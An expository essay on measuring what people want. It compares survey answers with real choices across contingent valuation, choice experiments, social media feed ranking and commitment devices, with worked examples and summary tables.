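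These results refute the claim that people's answers never respond to scale. They are weaker evidence that the answers respond by the right amount, because nobody has an independent measure of that amount. Carson also points out that the larger version is not always worth more, since people may welcome a few more wolves but dread having many more.

### How much do people overstate?

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. In one experiment that the NOAA panel discussed, researchers asked some people whether they would donate to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked others to donate on the spot. More people were willing to donate when the question was hypothetical, but those who did donate gave about as much as the hypothetical donors said they would.

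Several meta-analyses have pooled such comparisons, usually by dividing the hypothetical payment by the real one, so that a ratio of 1 means no bias. A 2001 meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet found an average ratio of about 3. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, included only studies that asked for real and hypothetical payments in the same way. It found a median ratio of 1.35, which means that in at least half of the comparisons people overstated what they would pay by 35% or less. The mean was 2.60 because a few studies had very high ratios, up to 25.

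*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on a much larger set of studies and found that stated willingness to pay was almost twice actual willingness to pay, as Crane reported in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). Kanya (2019) found an average ratio of 3.2, which fell to 1.79 in a formal meta-analysis. The most recent of these analyses, *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020), again found a mean ratio well above the median.

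| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | about 3 | |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | about 130 studies | almost 2 | |
| Kanya | 50 papers | 3.2 | |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies | 2.11 | 1.41 |

Dividing every survey answer by two would overcorrect the typical study and remove little of the exaggeration in the worst ones. The real payments are also imperfect benchmarks. Wuyang Hu noted that people usually make them in an experiment, sometimes knowing that researchers are watching, rather than in a shop or a charity's office.

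Researchers have three common ways to reduce the bias. With "cheap talk", they warn people that respondents tend to exaggerate and ask them not to. With a certainty follow-up, they ask people how sure they are of their answers. They can also stress that the answers matter, which economists call consequentiality. According to Crane, these methods reduced the gap by 41%, 99% and 95% respectively. The certainty figure may be misleadingly high, because analysts must choose how sure a person has to be before a yes counts, and a strict enough cut-off can make any survey agree with real payments.

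*Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found that the warning works better when the bias is large to begin with, which may explain why some earlier researchers thought it useless. Among the comparisons that Atozou and colleagues collected, the median ratio was 1.08 when researchers had used a method to reduce bias and 1.58 when they had not.

### Answers with consequences

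Carson doubts that we can learn much about good surveys from most of these experiments. In many of them, researchers repeatedly told one group that its answers would have no effect. He and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that people have a reason to answer truthfully when they believe the government may act on the results and make them pay.

Suppose the escort ships are worth v dollars to a woman and would cost her c. If saying yes raises by d the chance that the government provides them, it changes her expected benefit by d(v − c). As long as d is above zero, however small, she does best to say yes when the ships are worth more to her than they would cost her, and no when they are worth less. If d is zero, her answer doesn't affect her expected benefit, and the theory makes no prediction about what she will say.

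The argument holds only if she could not escape the tax and her answer would not affect what the government offers her later. It also explains why other questions produce misleading answers. If a charity asks whether she would donate, she can say yes to encourage a fundraising campaign and then let others donate. If a company asks whether she would buy a new product, she can say yes to make its launch more likely and decide later whether to buy it. If the product is already on sale, she may understate her interest in the hope of a lower price.

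Paul Samuelson predicted in 1954 that people would understate how much they value public goods to avoid paying for them. Carson and his co-authors found some support for this when they compared survey estimates with estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to go fishing. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey estimate averaged 0.89 times the behavioural one. But behavioural estimates also rest on assumptions, and they concern goods that people use. There is no such behaviour to compare with for pure passive use value, which is the value people place on something apart from using it. Referendums provide a closer comparison, and surveys worded like the ballot have predicted the results quite well when analysts count "don't know" as a no.

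### Hausman against Carson

The economist Jerry Hausman (2012) reached the opposite verdict in *Contingent Valuation*, published in the same journal issue. (He is not the Daniel Hausman who objected that choices depend on beliefs.) Two decades of research had convinced him that the method was hopeless. He named three remaining problems: people overstate what they would pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers respond poorly to how much of the good is on offer. He believed that respondents often have no settled preferences and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

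Both men had been involved in the Exxon Valdez case. Carson led the economic side of the government's damage assessment, and Hausman edited the volume from the conference that Exxon sponsored.

Carson's reply to the second problem is fairly convincing. Economic theory predicts a large gap between buying and selling prices for a public good that has no close substitute, and the gap is about as large in real markets as in surveys. The dispute over scope is harder to settle. Hausman wants surveys to pass an adding-up test. One group puts a value on saving the first of two bays, a second group on saving the other bay given that the first is already safe, and a third group on saving both. The first two values should add up to the third, but Hausman expects their sum to be much larger, even if one of the bays were fictitious.

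Carson answers that this test asks people to imagine having already received and paid for something, and that students failed a version of it with coffee and pizza. The students' failure shows that the inconsistency isn't limited to surveys, but not that the survey figures are right. An estimate based on inconsistent answers may depend heavily on how the researcher divided up the question.

Carson and Groves do not fully answer the charge that respondents invent their preferences either. Their argument gives a person a reason to report her preference honestly, but she must have a preference to report. Someone who first hears of Prince William Sound twenty minutes before voting on it may sincerely give an answer she has only just made up. Letting groups discuss the question first might help. However, voters in real referendums often know little too, and governments still treat the results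 as binding.

The two economists also disagree about what happens without a survey. Hausman prefers "no number" to a number from contingent valuation, and would leave the matter to experts and Congress. Carson replies that officials who have no number tend to use zero. He adds that an expert who considers only equivalent areas of habitat could approve destroying San Francisco Bay's wetlands in exchange for restored prairie in Nebraska. If the alternative is zero, a rough and probably inflated estimate seems better, at least for something as widely valued as Alaska's coast. Such an estimate is much less useful for deciding whether a project that costs 80% of the estimated value is worthwhile.

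Robert Johnston and colleagues updated the NOAA panel's advice with 23 recommendations in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (2017). They advise researchers to design surveys in which people believe their answers and payments have consequences, to test questionnaires thoroughly beforehand, and to report evidence that the results are valid. They also cover choice experiments, which were a small part of the field when the panel met.

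### Turning choices into weights

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways. The method is closely related to conjoint analysis, which market researchers developed to learn how much buyers value each feature of a product. Older forms of conjoint analysis ask people to rate or rank products, while newer ones usually ask them to choose between products.

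Market data often can't separate the effects of features that occur together. If all the flats near a park are also new, sales prices don't show whether buyers want the park or the new kitchens. In a survey, a researcher can invent an old flat by the park and a new one far from it.

Suppose a town wants to restore a wetland. The researcher first picks the attributes and their possible levels: 100 or 300 acres, with or without a footpath, for a one-off tax of $20, $30, $40 or $60. That makes 16 possible plans and 120 possible pairs, far too many for one person, so she selects a few pairs. Invented results for three of them might look like this:

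| Plan A | Plan B | Chose A |
|---|---|---|
| 300 acres, no path, $60 | 100 acres, no path, $20 | 38% |
| 300 acres, no path, $40 | 100 acres, no path, $20 | 62% |
| 100 acres, path, $30 | 100 acres, no path, $20 | 55% |

By the logit formula from the previous section, the logarithm of A's share divided by B's share equals the difference in utility between the plans, measured in units of noise. Let a be the weight of the extra 200 acres, b the weight of the path and m the weight of one dollar. The three rows then give:

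- a − 40m = ln(0.38/0.62) ≈ −0.5
- a − 20m = ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5
- b − 10m = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 20m = 1, so m is 0.05. Then a is 1.5 and b is 0.7. Dividing each by m, the weight of a dollar, gives a willingness to pay of 1.5/0.05 = $30 for the extra land and 0.7/0.05 = $14 for the path. The division also cancels the unit of noise.

The researcher can now predict how people would choose between plans they weren't asked to compare. A plan with 300 acres and a path for $50 has an advantage of 1.5 + 0.7 − 30 × 0.05 = 0.7 over the basic $20 plan, so about 67% of people should choose it. This assumes that a path is worth the same in a large wetland as in a small one, which the researcher cannot test with these three questions. A real study would use more pairs, let people reject both plans, and have a computer find the weights that best fit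 everyone's answers.

The example also shows why hypothetical bias does less damage to comparisons than to prices. If people take imaginary dollars half as seriously as real ones, the estimate of m is half what it should be. The land then appears to be worth $60 and the path $28. Both prices are double what they should be, but the land still appears to be worth about twice as much as the path. Arrow and colleagues reported that surveys in market research had similarly proved better at estimating relative demand than absolute demand.

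### A test against real votes

Swiss citizenship votes provided an unusual chance to check such weights against real decisions. Until 2003, some municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and voters received leaflets with details such as each applicant's age, sex, education and country of origin. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared the results of these votes with a survey in which Swiss citizens judged invented applicants described in the same terms.

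The researchers tried several formats. The best one showed respondents two applicants side by side, and its estimates of how much each attribute mattered were on average within about two percentage points of the effects in the real votes. This is impressive because the respondents' answers affected nobody and they might have wanted to hide a prejudice against certain nationalities. Evidently, survey answers can be informative even when they have no consequences. But the voters, like the respondents, paid nothing either way and had a short list of facts, so the match does not show that people can report a dollar value for a distant coastline.

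### The Moral Machine

Edmond Awad and colleagues used the same kind of analysis on moral judgments in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups varied in nine ways, including their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers used about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories to estimate how much each attribute raised the chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

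The number of answers is very large, but the respondents had chosen to visit the site, and young men were heavily overrepresented among them. More answers from the same kind of visitor would not fix that. Many critics also objected that popularity does not make a rule right. A German government ethics commission had already concluded in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by age or sex, whatever the public might prefer.

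In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray pointed out that the Moral Machine made visitors choose which group to save, so someone who thought social status should count for nothing had no way to say so. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both groups equally, most people chose it for attributes such as sex and status. Awad and colleagues could estimate how people trade one life against another when forced to, but their design could not detect that many would refuse the trade if allowed. The Exxon Valdez interviewers avoided a similar mistake by asking people why they had voted no.

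## How far do choices depart from what people say they want?

People's stated intentions predict their behaviour only moderately well. Researchers have compared what the same social media users say and do, and the ranking that keeps users on the site longest favours political posts they say they would rather not see. Whether people's words or their choices are better evidence of what they value depends on why the two differ, and weak self-control is only one possible reason.

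### Intentions and behaviour

Psychologists have studied the gap mainly in exercise, diet and other health habits. They ask people what they intend to do and check later what they did. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reported an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies, which means intentions account for about 18% of the variation in what people do (0.42 squared). *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 for exercise alone.

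Habit explains part of the correlation between intentions and behaviour. Someone who already jogs three times a week will probably intend to jog next week and then do it, whether or not the intention makes any difference. When researchers controlled for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.22.

Experiments give a better idea of what intentions cause. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. So intentions do seem to affect behaviour, but behaviour changed only about half as much as intentions did.

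Researchers can also count the people who don't do what they intended. Rhodes and de Bruijn found that 46% of those who intended to exercise did not, as Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond the cross‐section*.

Some of these failures may come from how researchers ask their questions. A survey might ask a man whether he intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, and later ask how many minutes he exercised in the past week. If he had flu that week, he will seem not to have followed through. Jekauc and colleagues suggest asking him every day from Monday to Friday whether he intends to go to Friday's fitness class, and then checking whether he went.

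Daily questions would also catch people who change their minds. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, about half of the variation in exercise intentions came from changes within the same person over time. Someone who plans on Monday to go to an exercise class and decides on Thursday to visit her mother instead has changed her intention rather than failed to act on it. Strong intentions are more stable and predict behaviour better than weak ones, according to Conner and Norman's earlier review, *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022).

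Some statements also predict behaviour better than others. People's views on whether an activity is pleasant predict changes in their behaviour (a correlation of 0.13 after controlling for past behaviour) better than their views on whether it is good for them (0.05). A man's remark that he hates running is probably a better guide to what he will do than his belief that running is healthy.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

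Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and watch time. In effect, they treat engagement as a revealed preference for more of the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by asking Twitter users directly.

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, to show roughly what users would see based only on whom they chose to follow. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

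The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
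| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm picked, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that the algorithm was a clear improvement.

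Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, they kept the ten the user most wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

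Earlier research on Facebook had suggested the opposite. Ranking by engagement showed users more content from people of their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, asking people what they want will not remove the bias, because their answers will reflect it.

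The result may also depend on the small pool of tweets. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side, but the algorithm had picked about half of the pool, which may have contained few of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The researchers observed their feeds only briefly, so the study cannot show how people would respond to such a feed over months.

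### Values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their values rather than with their opinions of particular posts. In autumn 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, and measured how important each user considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed.

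They compared the results with each user's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Users' stated values compared with | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.302 | | |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | | 0.254 | 0.222 |
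| Posts they reposted | | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify other values. It favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and held back posts about caring and dependability. The negative correlation between users' values and the values the algorithm amplified is weak, and in a second study it was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). Epstein and colleagues estimated the amplification of each value across all the feeds together, so the negative correlation shows that the algorithm favoured values many users rank low, not that it gave each user the opposite of what she believed.

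Replies may explain the mismatch. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted their values much less. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's algorithm gave each one a weight of 13.5, compared with 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. According to code that X published in 2023, the algorithm estimated the probability of each kind of reaction to a post, multiplied it by its weight and added up the results (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*).

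Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a friend's garden and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. If we count only likes (weighted 0.5) and replies (weighted 13.5), the photograph scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 13.5 = 0.0635. She is 1% likely to like an insulting post about her political party and equally likely to reply to it. That post scores 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.14, so it appears above the photograph. If she replies, the algorithm may learn to show her more insulting posts.

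Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replies cause the mismatch. Their engagement data contained 961 reactions from 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies.

X has since cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0, according to the weights it published in August 2026. If the weight on likes stayed the same, the garden and the insult would now both score 0.055. 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait". Bier also said that X had recently boosted predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

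Replies are hard to weight because they mean different things. Li and Gao class them as a sign of thought, since writing one takes more effort than clicking a heart. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46% of the reactions to tweets linking to credible sources and 33% of the reactions to those linking to less credible ones. But Epstein and colleagues suspect that many replies are angry confrontations. Both could be right. Michael Bernstein, a co-author of the X study, told Stanford HAI (*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat all engagement as a wish for more.

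### Why longer sessions can mean less utility

Companies that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the problem would remain even if a company cared only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

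In one model of app use, two systems control a user's behavior. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app, while System 1 reacts only to the current post. With probability p, a post appeals to System 1, and the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, System 2 decides whether to continue.

While System 2 is interested, each post is worth v to it on average. After each post, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it. Viewing any post also means giving up W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.

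A visit therefore has two parts. System 2 stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. System 1 then holds the user for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of these costs W and gives nothing in return. Adding the two parts gives:

- average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- average utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

For example, let W be 1, v be 2 and q be 0.8. Then the results depend on p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness":

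| p | Posts per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would last 14 posts and have a utility of −4, so System 2 never opens the app. If a company gradually made its posts more moreish, visits would lengthen from five posts towards ten, and the company would think it was making the user happier. But visits would be worth almost nothing to her by the time they neared ten posts, and she would suddenly quit when p passed 0.83.

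The company could also have lengthened visits by making posts that hold System 2's interest for longer. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.83, an average visit lasts six posts and has a utility of 6, compared with 4 for the six-post visit in the table. Someone who saw only the length of the visits could not tell these cases apart.

Moreish posts can benefit the user if they are also more valuable. Suppose v is 2 + p. When p rises from 0 to 0.5, utility rises from 5 to 6.5. When p reaches 0.8, utility is back down to 5, although visits have grown to nine posts. A company that keeps raising engagement would help its users at first and then harm them, and its session data would not show when to stop.

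The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume, without trying to prove it, that only System 2's preferences are the person's own. Someone who thinks that laughing at a silly video at midnight is worth something in itself would calculate utility differently. Because System 2 decides whether to open the app in the model, each visit is good evidence that the user expects to benefit, though the length of the visit is not. This evidence is weaker for real users, who often open an app without thinking about it.

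### Lottery choices and written instructions

People might describe their preferences badly even when there is little to tempt them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this with choices between lotteries. They asked 267 American adults to make 13 choices and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar cases. The participants could look back at their choices while writing, and their pay could depend on what the agent did. They then made 13 new choices themselves.

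An agent that had no information about a person correctly predicted 65% of their new choices. An agent that had only the person's written instructions predicted 71%, and one that had only their first 13 choices predicted 74%. An agent that had just two past choices did as well as the one with instructions if those choices came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal common inconsistencies. If they came from easy questions, in which one lottery was clearly better, accuracy was only 68%.

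The problem was mostly that people struggled to write useful instructions. When the AI model wrote a description based on a person's 13 choices, an agent that saw only this description predicted 73% of the new choices. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while the model's descriptions averaged 1,546.

Choices had the greatest advantage for people whose preferences were hard to summarise. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Standard theory rules this out, because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed no such patterns, and the advantage of choices grew as people showed more of them.

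People were also bad at telling whether their choices or their instructions worked better for them. Choices worked better for 46%, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked everyone to pick one of the agents to act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which was not significantly better than chance.

However, the experiment scored both agents on how well they predicted later choices, which favours the agent that had seen earlier choices. Suppose a man wants the highest average payment but often misjudges lotteries with many prizes. Whenever he repeats a mistake, an agent that copies it scores higher than one that follows his instruction to maximise the average payment, even if he would be grateful for the correction. The result shows that earlier choices predict later choices slightly better than instructions do, but not that they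 are better evidence of what people want.

AI models also differ in which source they follow. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both sources and the two pointed to different choices, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time.

### Why words and choices differ

Sometimes people's statements and choices are about different things. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like a particular one, whereas clicking on a tweet shows only that it seemed worth a moment's attention. A man can watch one video of a car crash without wanting a feed full of them, and a woman may reply to a bigoted post because she values tolerance. In such cases neither source is wrong, and researchers can shrink the gap by asking about the same thing that they measure.

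People may also say what makes them look good, which is a reason to trust their choices more, at least those they make in private. But the wish to look good probably doesn't explain much of the Twitter result. Someone who wanted to impress the researchers would presumably have rejected hostility towards either side, but users mainly rejected hostility towards their own. People may also engage with posts to look good. Reposts matched users' stated values better than likes or replies did, but a user's followers can see their reposts.

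If people have trouble putting their preferences into words, their choices deserve more weight than what they say, and they might agree themselves. An AI system can help by showing them examples to choose between, or by drafting a description for them to correct. The same difficulty may partly explain the hypothetical bias in surveys about money.

Weak self-control is the main reason to trust what people say they want over what they choose. *The Moderating Power of Impulsivity*, a review of research on intentions, found six studies, on drug use, diet, exercise and other behaviours, in which the effect of an intention on behaviour depended on how impulsive the person was. A usage log alone cannot show whether a person's choices result from weak self-control, but someone who knows she has trouble stopping should sometimes be willing to restrict her later choices in advance, even if she has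 to give something up to do so.

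## What does demand for commitment devices show?

Someone with a single stable ranking of her options never gains by losing some of them. She picks the best one available, so removing that one makes her worse off and removing any other makes no difference. She might accept a free restriction, but she wouldn't pay for one. If a woman pays for software that blocks an app after 9 p.m., she presumably expects that she would otherwise open it, and wishes now that she wouldn't. Her payment is evidence that her present preference conflicts with the one she will have later. Because the payment is a choice, an economist who distrusts surveys can accept this evidence.

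People use commitment devices to restrict or penalise their own later choices. Laibson's (2018) examples include deleting a distracting app and buying a pint of ice cream rather than a gallon. People also restrict their choices for reasons other than self-control. A man may lock up his savings because his relatives keep asking for loans, which shows a conflict with them, not with himself.

### Present bias

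Economists usually model the conflict as present bias, an extra preference for whatever comes now. In the standard formula, a person values a course of action at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what she gets today, u₁ what she gets tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and shrinks the future by the same proportion each day. The factor β shrinks everything after today, and a person with no present bias has a β of 1.

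Suppose a person's β is 0.5 and her δ is 1. A gym visit takes effort valued at −6 on the day and brings health benefits valued at 8 the day after. If she decides on the day, the visit is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, so she stays at home. If she thinks on Monday about going on Wednesday, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so the visit is worth 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = 1 and she plans to go. On Wednesday the value is −2 again, and she stays at home. Ordinary impatience cannot produce this reversal, because with δ alone, delaying the visit would shrink the value of the effort and the benefit by the same proportion, which wouldn't change whether the visit was worth making.

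Whether she wants a commitment device depends on what she expects of herself. A sophisticated person knows her own β, a naive person thinks it is 1, and many people are somewhere in between. Suppose she can sign a contract to pay a penalty P the day after a missed visit. She will go if β(8 + P) is more than 6. Three women who all have a β of 0.5 would then fare quite differently:

| What she thinks her β is | Penalty she thinks she needs | What she signs | Result |
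|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing | She stays at home |
| 0.7 | Just over 0.57 | A penalty of 1 | She stays at home and loses 1 |
| 0.5 | Just over 4 | A penalty of 5 | She goes |

The woman who half understands her problem does worst.

### Savings, cigarettes and phones

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested demand for commitment at a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or savings goal of their choice. It paid the same interest as a normal account, yet 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the account than in a control group, equal to about 81% of their average starting balance.

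Half the accounts never received a second deposit, and the average difference from the control group was significant only at the 10% level. A third group got the same home visit and encouragement to save, but was not offered the account. Its average balance did not differ significantly from that of the clients offered the account, though those clients were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

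Ashraf and her co-authors had also asked everyone to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Women who were impatient only about the present were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, as present bias predicts. The difference for men was small and could have been due to chance.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a harsher contract that the same bank offered to smokers. A smoker paid into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. He got the money back if he passed, and it went to charity if he failed. Only 11% signed up, but they deposited 550 pesos on average, about a fifth of a month's income. Smokers who were offered the contract were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass at six months than those who were not. In surprise tests at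 twelve months, with no deposit left to lose, they were still 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass, an increase of over a third on the control group's rate. Even so, 66% of those who signed up failed the six-month test.

This is stronger evidence of inner conflict than the savings accounts, because a smoker who only wanted to hide money from his family would hardly choose an account he could lose. (Karlan was president of a company that offers such contracts online, as the paper discloses.)

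Demand was much higher for phone limits. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases participants could not override it on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them for most of the twelve weeks. Use of Facebook, YouTube and four other tempting apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20, or 20 cents a day, to keep the feature for three weeks.

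These participants accepted a limit that would actually stop them, whereas the woman with the social media feed could dismiss hers and so gave up almost nothing by setting it. However, the participants had volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and the surveys guided them in setting limits to match their ideal screen time. Allcott and his co-authors expected smaller effects without that help.

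### Contracts people should not have signed

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered people in the Philippines an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty they set themselves. About 27% accepted, and 55% of those defaulted and lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Bad luck explains the defaults poorly, because it would have struck at all stages, and most clients either completed their plan or stopped right after the opening deposit. People who scored as more aware of their own present bias were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This roughly matches the pattern in the table above.

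People who commit may misjudge how much commitment they need, but *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) raises a more basic doubt about whether they want to commit at all. The researchers offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option is worse for anyone without a self-control problem, but 49% chose it. They also offered a reverse contract that paid $80 only for 11 visits or fewer. Across this and two similar thresholds, between 27% and 34% of people chose to commit to fewer visits. Nearly half of those who committed to more visits also committed to fewer.

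A person might sensibly want to commit to exercising more, or conceivably less, but not to both. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudged the contracts and that others like saying yes or felt they ought to. Mistakes raise take-up when few people want a contract. If 5% of people want one and one choice in ten is a mistake, 14% will choose it (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). Social pressure is also plausible, because Exley and Naecker found in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (2017) that people want these devices more when others can see their choice.

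The gym members did have self-control problems, and they partly knew it. Without any payment, they predicted 11.5 visits and made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues also asked how much they valued being paid $1 per visit. On average they expected to earn $12.92 but valued the offer at $18.30, which suggests they would pay for an incentive to go. Social pressure may have inflated that answer, but a stricter estimate based on larger payments was still $1.78 for each extra visit. Signing a contract, however, was a poor sign of self-knowledge. People who put a high value on the incentive were hardly more likely to sign. When the researchers reminded members of their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits, members valued the incentive more but were 8 percentage points less likely to sign a contract for extra visits.

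Allcott and his co-authors reply that phone limits are less open to this criticism. Their participants kept choosing limits for twelve weeks instead of accepting one unfamiliar contract on one day, and those who used limits more also reported more trouble controlling their phone use. This seems right, and it makes the phone experiment the best of the three as evidence that people knowingly want to restrict themselves.

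People whose earlier and later choices conflict may be less likely to commit. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a free grocery delivery service for 389 customers in poor areas of Chicago and Los Angeles, who did not know it was an experiment. Customers ordered food a week ahead. At the door, the delivery person surprised them with a chance to swap up to four items. In the first week 46% swapped something, and their new baskets had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories. Before later deliveries, customers could choose to give up the chance to swap. Among those who had swapped, 44% gave it up, compared with 60% of those who had not.

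Sadoff and colleagues conclude that people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them. Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, similarly found that the people who did not commit in a college canteen were the present-biased ones. Earlier experiments mostly found a weak link in the opposite direction, so the relationship probably varies with the setting. A simpler explanation for the grocery result is that a customer who swapped her spinach for crisps and enjoyed them might want the chance to do it again.

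### Why few people commit

Outside experiments, people rarely buy commitment devices. This is not good evidence against inner conflict, because a naive person with a conflict sees no need for a device and a sophisticated person may have good reasons to refuse one.

The sophisticated woman with a β of 0.5 never goes to the gym unaided. Suppose that on some days she is ill and a visit would cost her 20 instead of 6. If a contract forces her to go whatever happens, she gains 2 on a normal day (8 − 6) and loses 12 on a bad one (8 − 20), so she should refuse it if more than one day in seven is bad. A penalty of 5 is more flexible, because on a bad day she can stay at home and pay, but she should refuse that too if more than two days in seven are bad. Her conflict is equally severe however often she is ill, so her refusal shows only that her weeks are unpredictable.

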